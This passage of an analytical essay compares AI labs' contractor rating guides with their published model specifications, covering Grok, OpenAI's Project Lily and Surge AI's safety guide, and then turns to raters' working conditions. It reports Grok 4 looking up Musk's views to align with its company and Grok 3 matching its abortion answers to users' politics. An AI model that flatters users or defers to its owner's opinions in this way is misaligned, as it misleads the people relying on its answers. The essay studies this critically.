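A better test keeps the model the same and changes only the prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test close to this, in which the Times put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July 6 prompt it named the left. By July 11, changes to the prompt had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

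The Times also tested a business version of Grok whose prompt left out xAI's political instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If tutors' ratings had given Grok a strong right-wing slant, that version should have shown it too. Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion and discrimination, where the influence of the tutors' document should have been easiest to see because it was largely about race and gender. The ratings may still have made Grok less left-leaning than it would otherwise have been, but the test couldn't detect that without a version of Grok that had never received them.

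Reports of another failure came within days of the July posts. When asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model was trying "to align itself with the company". The tenth principle in the tutors' document forbids impersonating Musk, but a model can adopt his opinions without pretending to be him. xAI changed the prompt to require independent analysis.

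Newer models behave differently, but the reasons are no clearer. Timoneda tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 that July. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then twice pressed for a direct answer. An AI judge scored the answers that took a position on a scale from 0 (strongly against abortion) to 10 (strongly for it). Grok 3 matched its answers to the user's politics, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, averaging 3.58 with moderate and 0.83 with strong ones, but it gave strongly liberal users answers near the middle, between 3.9 and 4.7 depending on the turn.

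If refusals count as a neutral 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, and the change almost disappears. Timoneda stresses that the data don't show whether xAI intended the change. In the data, though, both versions do something that the tutors' document prohibited in early 2025, when it said Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". xAI may have dropped the rule by then, or something else in training may have outweighed it. Timoneda points to one possible influence, which is that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, and models learn to provide them.

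In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of 479 US midterm races, three times per race. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 952 of its 1,038 major-party picks (92%), and that GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. SpaceXAI did not comment in time for TechCrunch's report on the study.

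Much of Grok's preference seems to depend on what it reads while answering. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. That test changed two things at once, but Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok also refused in 27 of 30 cases without web access. The researchers also found extra instructions hidden from the user in some of Grok's requests. Training could still have taught Grok which sites to search for and trust, and tutors who rated answers along with their sources would have helped teach it this.

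## Rating guides at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with their published specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more detailed specifications than Google, Meta or xAI, so it is easier to tell whether a rating guide for one of their models agrees or conflicts with the published rules. For ChatGPT, a reader can compare what OpenAI's raters had to do about a behavior, such as flattering the user, with what OpenAI told the public about it. The comparison is weaker for Anthropic because the only long safety guide that reporters have connected with its model Claude belongs to a vendor, Surge AI, and the connection is loose. A comparison may also become possible for Microsoft, which Constantin mentions published an AI rulebook in September 2026, but the leaked Copilot instructions are mostly about the quality of image edits and leave little to compare.

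### OpenAI's own instructions, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI published some of its raters' instructions before it had a Model Spec. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 and the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked four to nine responses to each request, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If they had split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, about 84% would have chosen the same response in each pair, which is close to the invented 85% in the poker example.

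The paper includes an excerpt from the contractors' instructions, which called for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response answered the question the user meant to ask, didn't ramble, and didn't assume that "football" meant the American game. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. A contractor could still favor a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, contractors asked themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

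That excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluations. When contractors labeled the training data, they instead put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explained that doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. They reversed the order for the evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

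Suppose a user asked InstructGPT for a convincing fake letter from a bank, and one response supplied the letter while the other declined. Raters following the training instructions should prefer the letter, while those following the evaluation instructions should prefer the refusal. OpenAI was therefore rewarding a response in training that it would have marked down in the final test. This is a clearer case of rating instructions prevailing over a company's stated aim than any leaked document provides, because the aim, the instructions and the training can all be shown to belong to the same model. It falls short of the override claim only because OpenAI had no published specification in 2022, and because the researchers knew about the conflict and accepted it.

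When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did, as would be expected from the rule that put helpfulness first during training. But any model that had become better at following instructions might do the same, so the result doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

In February 2023, after complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased, OpenAI published a post titled *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* along with three pages of guidelines for its raters, whom it then called "reviewers". The guidelines dated from July 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. On a controversial topic, the model was supposed to offer to describe several viewpoints and avoid siding with any of them. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, it was supposed to write one without qualifiers. It was not supposed to argue in its own voice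 for ideas that had led to massive loss of life, such as slavery or genocide, but it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

For these topics the rating guide was also the published specification, so the two couldn't conflict. But OpenAI said that some of its guidance was very general, and that it met with reviewers weekly to answer their questions. Those answers could determine the result of a comparison as much as the written guide did, and OpenAI never published them.

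OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and said it intended researchers and data labelers to use it as guidelines when creating data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It had not yet used the Spec in its published form, but had based parts of it on documentation already in use for that purpose. The Spec therefore derives partly from instructions for raters. If a later rating guide agrees with the Spec, the guide may have followed the Spec, or the Spec may have followed an older guide. Where the two documents agree, we can't tell which one training follows, so the informative cases are those where they differ.

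### Project Lily

The most recent OpenAI guide to become public is for Project Lily, which Cox described in September 2026. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's conversation with ChatGPT. The dashboard omits the username, but it sometimes shows a summary of the user's "memories" above the conversation, with what the person has used ChatGPT for and perhaps where they live. The contractor then writes a summary of what the user wants, compares four responses, highlights at least three passages and scores each response from 1 to 7.

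According to the guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors mark responses down for sycophancy, mimicry, claims of human experience or emotion, cluttered formatting, and emoji. Sycophancy has particularly worried OpenAI since a 2025 update made one of its models flatter users.

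Lily collects some of the information that a choice between two responses leaves out. The highlights and critiques record the contractor's reasons, and the scores record how much better one response seemed than another. Training could treat scores of 7 and 2 as further apart than scores of 5 and 4 if OpenAI keeps the numbers, but both pairs give the same preference label if it keeps only the order. Four responses with different scores also give six preference labels, one for each pair, from a single reading of the conversation.

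The second step probably matters more than it seems to, because the contractor decides what the user wants before scoring any response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new Model Spec about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences, and to mention them when appropriate, without treating its own prediction as the user's decision. Two contractors can both follow the Lily guide and still score the same response to this user differently. One who summarizes the request as "wants the email polished" may regard a suggestion to wait until morning as clutter, while another who writes "wants to settle a dispute with a colleague" may give the response with that suggestion the highest score.

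Some contractors also have to work out what the user wanted from incomplete text. OpenAI runs conversations through its Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details, before contractors read them. OpenAI says the filter can miss some details and remove too many others, especially in short texts. If it deletes a city's name from a question about train times, the contractor can't tell whether a response gives the right station.

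The documents don't name the model that wrote the four responses. Responses from four versions of ChatGPT would suit an evaluation, while four attempts by one version would suit training a reward model. Cox writes that the documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to anthropomorphize itself, whereas Google has never conceded that GlobalLogic's ratings train its models. But Cox may be using "training" for any work that helps to improve a model, and OpenAI's comments in the article are about privacy, not how it uses the ratings.

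### Lily's rules and the Model Spec

OpenAI released the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026, about six weeks after Cox's article. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the five values and the defaults OpenAI kept. The table compares both with Lily's rules.

| Lily guide | Model Spec of October 2026 | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the user's intent | Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation | Same |
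| Mark down sycophancy | Don't tell people what they seem to want to hear | Same |
| Mark down claims to human experience or emotion | Be truthful about what the model knows and does | More specific |
| Prefer a style that is "appropriately warm" | Attend to the circumstances of the people affected | More specific |
| Mark down clutter | Most detailed style rules retired; style adapts to what people prefer | Absent |
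| Mark down emoji | As for clutter | Absent, but contrary if the user wants emoji |
| Mark down mimicry | As for clutter | Absent, but contrary if the user wants the model to match their style |
| Escalate tasks with safety concerns or personal information | Governs the model's conduct, not the raters' | Absent |

The two rules that are the same in both documents are of little use for judging which document matters, because they have a common origin. The rows marked "more specific" are more useful. "As a parent, I know how hard bedtime can be" is false when a chatbot writes it, so the value of honesty already excludes it. "I'm so glad the surgery went well" is harder to judge, because it could be a claim to feel an emotion or just good manners. Honesty alone doesn't settle that case, but a contractor who follows the Lily guide closely would mark the sentence down.

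The same contractor also has to reward warmth. "That sounds exhausting" is warm without claiming any feeling, unlike "my heart aches for you." A reward model trained on these scores could learn to give higher scores to sympathy that never mentions the speaker's own feelings. The Spec doesn't recommend this style, and the contractors may not have noticed that they were teaching it.

OpenAI described its cuts to the Spec as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that they went beyond style, removing references to kindness and most of two sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious". If he is right, the Spec now leaves more of ChatGPT's character to other influences, possibly including a line about warmth in a rating guide.

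How the rules on clutter and emoji relate to OpenAI's published specification depends on the date. Until October, the specification covered such matters. The February 2025 edition had sections on conversational style and formatting, and in March 2026 *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) still listed personality and style among the Spec's subjects. So when Cox saw the Lily guide, its rule against clutter probably made a published rule more specific. From October 29, the same rule filled a gap in the specification. The guide may also have been an early sign of the revision.

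The Spec arguably lets each user decide on style, rather than leaving it open, because OpenAI wants style to adapt to what people prefer. On that reading, a uniform penalty for emoji is at best an estimate of the majority's taste. If 30% of users like emoji, the best a uniform rule can do is suit the other 70% by leaving emoji out. But the model could also suit users whose memories show that they like emoji, and contractors who applied the penalty mechanically would be training it not to. A contractor who reads the memories summary first might make an exception, but Cox's account doesn't include a rule for such cases.

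A contractor's flat penalty also fails to record how the Spec ranks its rules. Mowshowitz explains that context alone can override the guidelines, only a user's explicit request can override some other rules, and nothing can override the firmest. If contractors take a point off for emoji even when the user asked for them, the reward model learns to treat a weak default as a firm rule. That would be an override in the strict sense, though a trivial one.

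Lily has less to do with the firm rules, which deal with serious harm. Contractors escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns, and if those tasks then leave the project, they don't train the reward model, as with the prompts that Meta's contractors rejected. Lily also uses real conversations, so contractors see many ordinary requests for each dangerous one. This makes the project a good way to shape ChatGPT's manner but a poor way to teach it when to refuse. OpenAI has other means for that. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the Spec as one part of a strategy that also includes usage policies, testing and monitoring.

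Some published rules are hard for any contractor to apply. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. As with Meta's ban on romantic roleplay with minors, contractors may not know the user's age, though in OpenAI's case the memories summary might reveal it. If a 14-year-old asks for dieting tips and the contractor assumes the user is an adult, the contractor may give the highest score to a response that violates the teen principles.

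The comparison best supports the claim that rating guides fill gaps in the published specifications. The Lily guide has rules on clutter, emoji and claimed emotion where the Spec now has only general values, and Cox's documents describe the work as a way to change how ChatGPT writes. But this evidence doesn't show that the reward followed those rules. Contractors may not apply them, and at least one vendor has dismissed people working on OpenAI projects for having AI do the work. OpenAI also may not have meant to leave the gaps to raters. In its October announcement, it wrote that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America adds that the company is exploring new training methods to teach those values. If those methods work, models may use their own judgment in some cases that a rating guide would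 otherwise decide.

The influence claim is likely for Lily but unproven, since it depends on how OpenAI uses the scores. The override claim has almost no support. Lily's only conflicts with the Spec involve users who want emoji or want ChatGPT to write the way they do, and contractors may well make exceptions for them. The Spec may also be too easy a test, because a rating guide can't contradict it in cases it doesn't decide. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations point the same way, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

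### The Surge AI safety guidelines

Surge AI supplies contractors to AI companies through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech. In July 2025 the business magazine Inc. found that Surge had left an 83-page training document, "Updated Safety Guidance", open to anyone with the link (*Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*, 2025). Surge had last updated the document on July 16, 2024, and took it offline after Inc. contacted the company.

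The guide's introduction told contractors that most of the changes let chatbots "do MORE than we allowed them to do before". It said that contractors who marked a response unsafe although they thought it was fine might be misreading the rules or "overthinking it." This instruction is unusual because it makes the contractor's own opinion a check on whether they have understood the guide. It gave contractors who were stricter than the rules a reason to reconsider, but Inc. doesn't quote a matching warning for those who were more lenient.

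Many of the rules depend on small differences in wording. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" If someone asks how people break into office buildings, it can explain in general terms how intruders avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. It can't give instructions for making a 3D gun, but it can describe how manufacturers make guns and compare different kinds. It should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an agenda, but if asked for a good joke about gay people, it should tell one that isn't insulting. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that contractors have to work out whether a prompt comes from curiosity or a dangerous intention. The office-building rule saves them some of that work by treating the phrasing of a question as a sign of intention, although someone planning a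 break-in can rephrase the question.

Under the rating rules, medical advice is "always prohibited", and the chatbot should send the user to a healthcare professional instead. Claims that AI will take over the world don't count as dangerous content, and contractors mark them "Unrelated to Safety."

In May 2023, Anthropic published the constitution that was still current in July 2024, a list of short principles for a model to use when judging which of two responses was better. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer text in which it mostly explains the reasons for what it wants.

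| Surge guideline, July 2024 | Constitution of 2023 | Constitution of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Never give medical advice; refer the user to a professional | Same: prefer the response that doesn't offer medical advice, though general medical questions are fine | Contrary: speak frankly about the user's situation, as a friend with a doctor's knowledge would |
| Refuse "how do I break in?" but explain in general how people do | More specific: prefer the response that doesn't encourage or support illegal behavior | Similar: consider everyone who might plausibly send that message, and what exactly they ask for |
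| Mark claims of an AI takeover as unrelated to safety | Possibly contrary: prefer the response that poses less existential risk to humanity | Largely a different question: the firm rules concern what Claude does, not what people claim about AI |

The medical rule in Surge's guide matched Anthropic's published principle almost exactly in 2024, but it contradicts the 2026 constitution, which came 18 months after the guide. The constitution argues against this kind of rule, using the example of a model that learns to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even when that isn't in the person's interest. Anthropic worries that such a model might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

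The takeover rule is the best candidate for a conflict between Surge's guide and the principles published at the time. If a user asks a chatbot what it would do with unlimited power, one response might cheerfully describe putting humanity under the chatbot's control, while another declines the fantasy and explains why people should oversee AI. Several of the 2023 principles concerned risks to humanity's long-term existence and would favor the second response. A contractor following Surge's guide would probably find no safety violation in either and choose the livelier one. As with Meta's standards, though, the guide only removes a penalty for the takeover story and includes no instruction to prefer it.

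All of this assumes that the guide was connected to Claude, and the evidence for that is weak. Inc. names Google and OpenAI among Surge's clients and never mentions Anthropic. Futurism's retelling added Claude as an example of the commercial models that Surge hires people to train. The example is accurate, since Surge's website lists Anthropic as a customer on a page that mentions Claude 3, a model from March 2024. But Surge could work for Anthropic without using this guide.

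The guide could equally have been used for an OpenAI project, in which case the medical rule would have conflicted with the Model Spec of May 2024. OpenAI wanted its models to give users information on medical, legal and financial matters without giving regulated advice, and to keep any disclaimer brief. A chatbot that only sent people to a doctor would not have done this. However, OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in that form for training, so even this conflict might not have affected how its models were trained.

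A Surge spokesperson told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". Surge had updated it only a year earlier, but it could still have been several years old. The spokesperson also said that the examples were provocative because "our models learn what dangerous looks like" from them, so the guide may have helped train a model, though perhaps only one of Surge's own.

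Neither Inc. nor Futurism reports a comment from Anthropic on the guidelines. Its known response concerns a different Surge document, a spreadsheet of websites that contractors could or could not use while working on Anthropic's AI. Business Insider also reported on that document in July 2025, and beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reproduces part of the story. The spreadsheet listed Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine* among the permitted sources, and *The New York Times* and Reddit among the excluded ones. Anthropic replied that it had played no part in making the spreadsheet, which the vendor had created, and had not known about it until that day.

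That answer matters more to the three claims than anything in the 83 pages. The project documents behind the spreadsheet were definitely for Anthropic's AI, while the safety guidelines may not have been. If Anthropic's account is right, then on at least one project people who helped to refine Claude followed rules that Anthropic had neither written nor seen. Anthropic's published constitution at the time contained nothing about which newspapers to use. A vendor could therefore fill a gap in a client's specification without the client knowing the gap existed.

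Surge AI also advertises that Anthropic's researchers can design and launch their own rating jobs quickly, without spending months on long guidelines. Anthropic's raters may therefore work mostly from short instructions written by its own staff, in which case the 83 pages are irrelevant to Claude. Or Anthropic may not need to write long guidelines because Surge AI already has some.

The safety guidelines could have affected a particular version of Claude only if four things were true: Surge used them for client work, despite its denial; the client was Anthropic; Anthropic trained that version on the ratings; and Anthropic did not first replace Surge's rules with its own. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the probability of all four would be about 6%. The 50% figure is invented, and someone who trusts Surge's denial would put the first probability much lower.

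## What raters report doing with their instructions

We mostly have to rely on raters themselves to learn whether they do what a leaked guide asks, and only a few have spoken. Ten current and former GlobalLogic workers talked to the Guardian in 2025, and half a dozen talked to The Christian Science Monitor for *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* (2024). Cox's September 2026 article on dismissals from OpenAI projects draws on internal documents and interviews with four contractors. The largest source is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), for which AWU-CWA (a union of Google workers) and TechEquity (an advocacy group) surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them.

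Testimony like this can show that something happened on a project, but not how common it is. Workers with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, and the union found its respondents through social media and workers' own networks. Many of them also do other work, such as rating search results or moderating videos. Some raters are more positive about the work. Khaleda Khan, one of four journalists interviewed for Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, spent six months at xAI tracing how Grok arrived at its answers and correcting facts it had made up. She was surprised by how much of her reporting experience she could use.

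### Too little time and too little knowledge

GlobalLogic's raters told the Guardian that the company had cut the time for a task from 30 minutes to 15. A worker at Digitive, which supplies staff to GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day with five minutes for each task. In written testimony quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, a contractor on Gemini, backed by seven colleagues, described completing close to "a thousand tasks a day", which leaves about 29 seconds per task in an eight-hour day. These tasks were presumably simpler than the ones with a 30-minute timer, but 29 seconds is still too short to consult a long guide.

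In the union's survey, 69% of workers had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker on Scale AI's platform Outlier described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. The same worker had been given five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

More than 60% of raters said they skipped or escalated tasks for lack of time at least once in a while. This reduces guesswork in the ratings, but it also changes which responses get rated. If careful raters skip the long answers, the labels for those answers come mostly from raters willing to rush.

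A hurried rating can still follow the rules. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes Bloomberg's 2023 interviews with several people who rated Bard for the vendors Appen and Accenture. In its guidelines, Google told them to judge an answer from "your current knowledge or quick web search" and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge whether Bard had given a helpful and truthful dosage for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater who approved a wrong dose after a three-minute search may have followed the instructions, because Google had set a low standard for accuracy.

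The Guardian's interviewees described similar problems two years later. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* reports that raters still had to check answers on subjects they didn't know, and that the woman who worked on text about chemotherapy was also under pressure to work faster.

Hiring experts doesn't solve this if the vendor doesn't use their expertise. A worker with a PhD told the union's researchers that the vendor had recruited specialists in areas of biology but soon gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. According to the survey's summary, 87% of respondents regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, but in the survey's own breakdown, only 46% said this happened several times a week or more, and another 37% said at least once a month. Even 46% is bad for a company that assumes raters apply its guide as written.

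### Changing rules and consensus meetings

Raters who spoke to the Guardian also said that guidelines changed too quickly for them to apply consistently. Similarly, a fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions seemed "thrown together" and went through three or four revisions in a row. This worker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. Even careful raters can give opposite verdicts if they last read different versions of the instructions.

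In the poker example, if half the raters still use a guide without the rule against moralizing, 65% of all raters choose the answer without the lecture instead of 85%, and the reward gap is +0.62 instead of +1.73. A reporter who obtained the new guide would have an accurate copy of a rule that only half the labels reflected.

When two raters disagreed, GlobalLogic held consensus meetings where they were supposed to settle on one answer. Raters told the Guardian that the more forceful person tended to win. Some disagreements would have been hard to settle any other way. Hayes Hightower Cooper, who rated Gemini's answers on criteria such as grammar, clarity and sensitivity, told The Christian Science Monitor about a question on whether Rohit Sharma or Virat Kohli was the best cricketer. Gemini chose Sharma based on batting averages and then Kohli based on match wins, and a rater can't use any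 of those three criteria to decide which statistic matters.

A consensus meeting can also make ratings look better than they are. Suppose two raters each apply the guide correctly 70% of the time, independently. They agree on 58% of tasks. If they meet to settle each disagreement, and the more forceful rater always prevails but is right in only half of these cases, agreement rises to 100% while the share of correct labels stays at 70%. A company that measures quality by agreement would mistake this for a large improvement, and would lose the disagreements that could have revealed an unclear rule.

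A meeting helps if the person with the better argument wins. But Allison Harbin, another GlobalLogic worker on Gemini, complained that the people with the final say on ethical questions and disputes about wording weren't ethicists.

Raters can also ask a reviewer about a task before they submit it. A screenwriter named Fowler, whose account Longreads excerpts, wrote rubrics and waited in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk through tasks with a reviewer. Between February and April 2026, she was hired for and dropped from seven projects on four platforms. Someone who changes projects that often has little time to master any one guide, and is likely to rely more on a reviewer's spoken answers, which leaked documents don't include, than on the guide itself.

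### The rules that reviewers enforce

Raters have a strong reason to care about a rule when it affects their pay or whether they keep the work. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India, told the Reuters Institute that her earnings from labeling data for Invisible Technologies depended on how many tasks she completed. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, and found that good earnings depended partly on satisfying "each platform’s unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Only 14% of workers in the union's survey thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and the rest have to infer them from what reviewers reject.

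Scoring raters by review favors rules that reviewers can check quickly. Suppose a guide tells raters to prefer accurate answers and to mark down cluttered ones. Checking accuracy takes ten minutes, but clutter is visible at a glance. A rater who ignores either rule breaks it on 30% of tasks. The reviewer, who is also in a hurry, catches nine in ten mistakes about clutter but only one in ten about accuracy. The rater therefore scores 73% when ignoring the clutter rule and 97% when ignoring the accuracy rule.

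Those numbers are invented, except for the 97%, which is the accuracy rate GlobalLogic expected from one Texas worker who spoke to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A rater in the example could meet that target without checking any facts, and would finish far more tasks than a colleague who checked them. The guide would still contain both rules, but only the rule about clutter would reliably affect the ratings.

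The Texas worker also had to rate responses that the documents defining accuracy didn't cover. When the guide doesn't cover a response, "accurate" can only mean that the rater agrees with whoever checks the rating. A worker at the vendor Telus described weekly quality-control tasks, though his training covered only simple cases and he also had to rate complicated ones.

Sometimes the reviewer knows less than the rater. A business expert on Outlier said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their response. Managers preferred not to deal with appeals and told workers to raise their average by doing more good tasks. The expert then had an incentive to give the answer the reviewer expected. Reviewers can therefore spread a mistaken reading of a guide as effectively as a correct one.

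On OpenAI's projects, the rule with the clearest penalty is the ban on using AI. One contractor told Cox that using it was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Under their guide, they can't use AI themselves, even Grammarly or a translation tool, and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They are also barred from explaining their suspicions. This makes sense as a precaution against cheating, but an honest contractor who is wrongly suspected can't find out what to change.

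The ban could affect what models learn, even though it has nothing to do with what makes a good chatbot answer. It gives contractors who write demonstrations a reason to avoid em dashes, or words that sound like a chatbot's, so that they don't arouse suspicion. A model that imitates those demonstrations would pick up the habit, and no rule in the writing guide would explain it. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

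### AI use, sabotage and spam

Two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. One said that when contractors post suspicious work in Slack and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. But they only post work that looks suspicious, so we can't infer from this what share of all the work is AI-generated. OpenAI declined to comment.

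A rating made with AI can still follow the guide. A contractor who pastes the whole guide into a chatbot may get a more literal application of it than a tired person would give. If the contractor only asks which response is better, the rating reflects the chatbot's preferences, which may come from another company's training. Some contractors may choose a response themselves and have AI write the explanation, so that only the preference label is a human judgment. Cox warns that models trained on AI-generated text may get worse, which applies most directly to demonstrations and written critiques.

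A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described sabotaging the ratings by sometimes ignoring the results and choosing at random, and at other times picking the worst output on purpose. They doubted it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but said "it does feel like I’m getting paid to make AI worse", according to Cox. This is one anonymous account, and the article doesn't connect the sabotage to any particular company's model.

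In June 2025, the magazine Inc. reported on internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI program that was supposed to have specialists help train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents described the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

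A former manager said that Google's projects could require degrees, but nobody verified them. The manager's team once received 800 spammers in a single batch and didn't have enough people to track them down. Supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-written text. The later guide for reviewers on OpenAI projects rejects all such tools as unreliable.

Scale AI's spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". That could be true even if a great deal of spam reached Scale AI, as long as little of it reached Google. The documents and the former workers' memories are not enough to establish how much got through. Gibberish is easy to remove, but only someone who knows the subject would notice incorrect information in good English, which makes it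 more worrying.

### How much quality control can repair

A company can tolerate some careless raters if it has several people judge the same responses, audits a sample, filters out suspicious work and removes the people responsible for it. These methods deal well with scattered errors but work badly when most raters make the same error.

The table shows this with invented numbers. In the first three rows, raters compare the two poker answers under the rule against moralizing. In the last row, they compare the correct answer about a heart drug with the fluent but wrong one, and none of them has the time or knowledge to check the facts. A label is right if it favors the answer the guide was meant to favor.

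| Raters | One rating is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 85% choose the answer without the lecture | 85% | 97% |
| The same, but 10% of raters choose at random | 81.5% | 95% |
| The same, but 10% always choose the lecture | 76.5% | 91% |
| Nobody checks the drug facts | 35% | 24% |

The anonymous saboteur was probably right to doubt their influence. Raters who always picked the lecture would have to make up more than 41% of the group to reverse the preference, and raters who chose at random could never reverse it. Repeated ratings correct most of the error in both cases, but they make the result worse in the last row, because each additional rater takes the same shortcut. To fix that, the company would have to give raters more time or use raters who know the subject.

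Audits have the same weakness if the auditors work under the same time limits. A pharmacist with half an hour per answer would catch the wrong dose that a second generalist with three minutes would probably miss. Quality-control tasks with known answers work only if someone knowledgeable wrote the answers and the tasks are as hard as the real ones.

Vendors can remove workers by mistake. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says it invests heavily in detecting AI use and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. But Scale AI's exposed files, as Ticong reported, included the names of contractors who had been "mistakenly banned". In the union's survey, 31% of workers said a vendor had suspended them. One Outlier worker lost three months of work before a manager arranged their return. The worker concluded that an automated flag had been the only reason for the suspension.

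Scale AI's attempts to stop the spam were even cruder. In memos and guidelines, the company called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This would have removed honest raters along with spammers, but missed anyone who disguised their location. It could also change ratings on questions where people in different countries reasonably disagree.

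A filter that removes raters for disagreeing with the majority can also remove those who follow the guide. If most raters skip a difficult rule, the ones who still apply it will look unreliable. Without them, the remaining ratings are more consistent but match the guide less closely.

### What this means for the three claims

The influence claim holds even if quite a lot of the rating is careless. In the poker example, 45% of raters chose the answer without the lecture when there was no rule. The vote would be even if the rule led only about 9% of raters to choose that answer every time. But the raters' accounts make it harder to predict from a guide which of its rules will have an effect. Rules that are easy to check are likely to affect the labels, such as the aim in Cox's documents from Project Lily that ChatGPT should not present itself as human. An instruction to verify a dose is less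 likely to affect them, even if the company cares about it far more.

Even when the guide has a rule for a case that the published specification leaves open, that rule may not fill the gap. The label may come instead from a reviewer's habit, the more forceful person in a consensus meeting or a chatbot that the rater consulted. These are all part of the rating process, so contractors' work may still settle the case. But a reader who then treats the leaked guide as the operative specification will get the wrong answer.

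When raters follow the guide poorly, it is less likely to override the published specification. In the earlier example with a model grader, more than 91% of raters had to prefer the answer that the specification disfavored for the guide to override it. If 10% of raters choose at random, 96% of the others have to prefer that answer. The published specification can therefore win more often, but only because the grader already represents it in training. If nothing else in training represents it, careless ratings weaken the guide without strengthening the published specification.

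Raters' shortcuts can also override both documents. If Bard's raters, with three minutes and no knowledge of the drug lisinopril, chose the more fluent answer, training on their choices could reward a dangerous dose that neither Google's safety policy nor the guidelines called for.

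## Experiments on instructions, raters and reward models

An experiment that changes only the rating guide can show how the guide affects raters' labels, which interviews with raters can't. Most studies cover only one step between a guide and a chatbot, so we have to combine evidence on four links: from instructions to labels, from raters' knowledge to labels, from labels to the model, and from the published text to the model's behavior.

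### From instructions to labels

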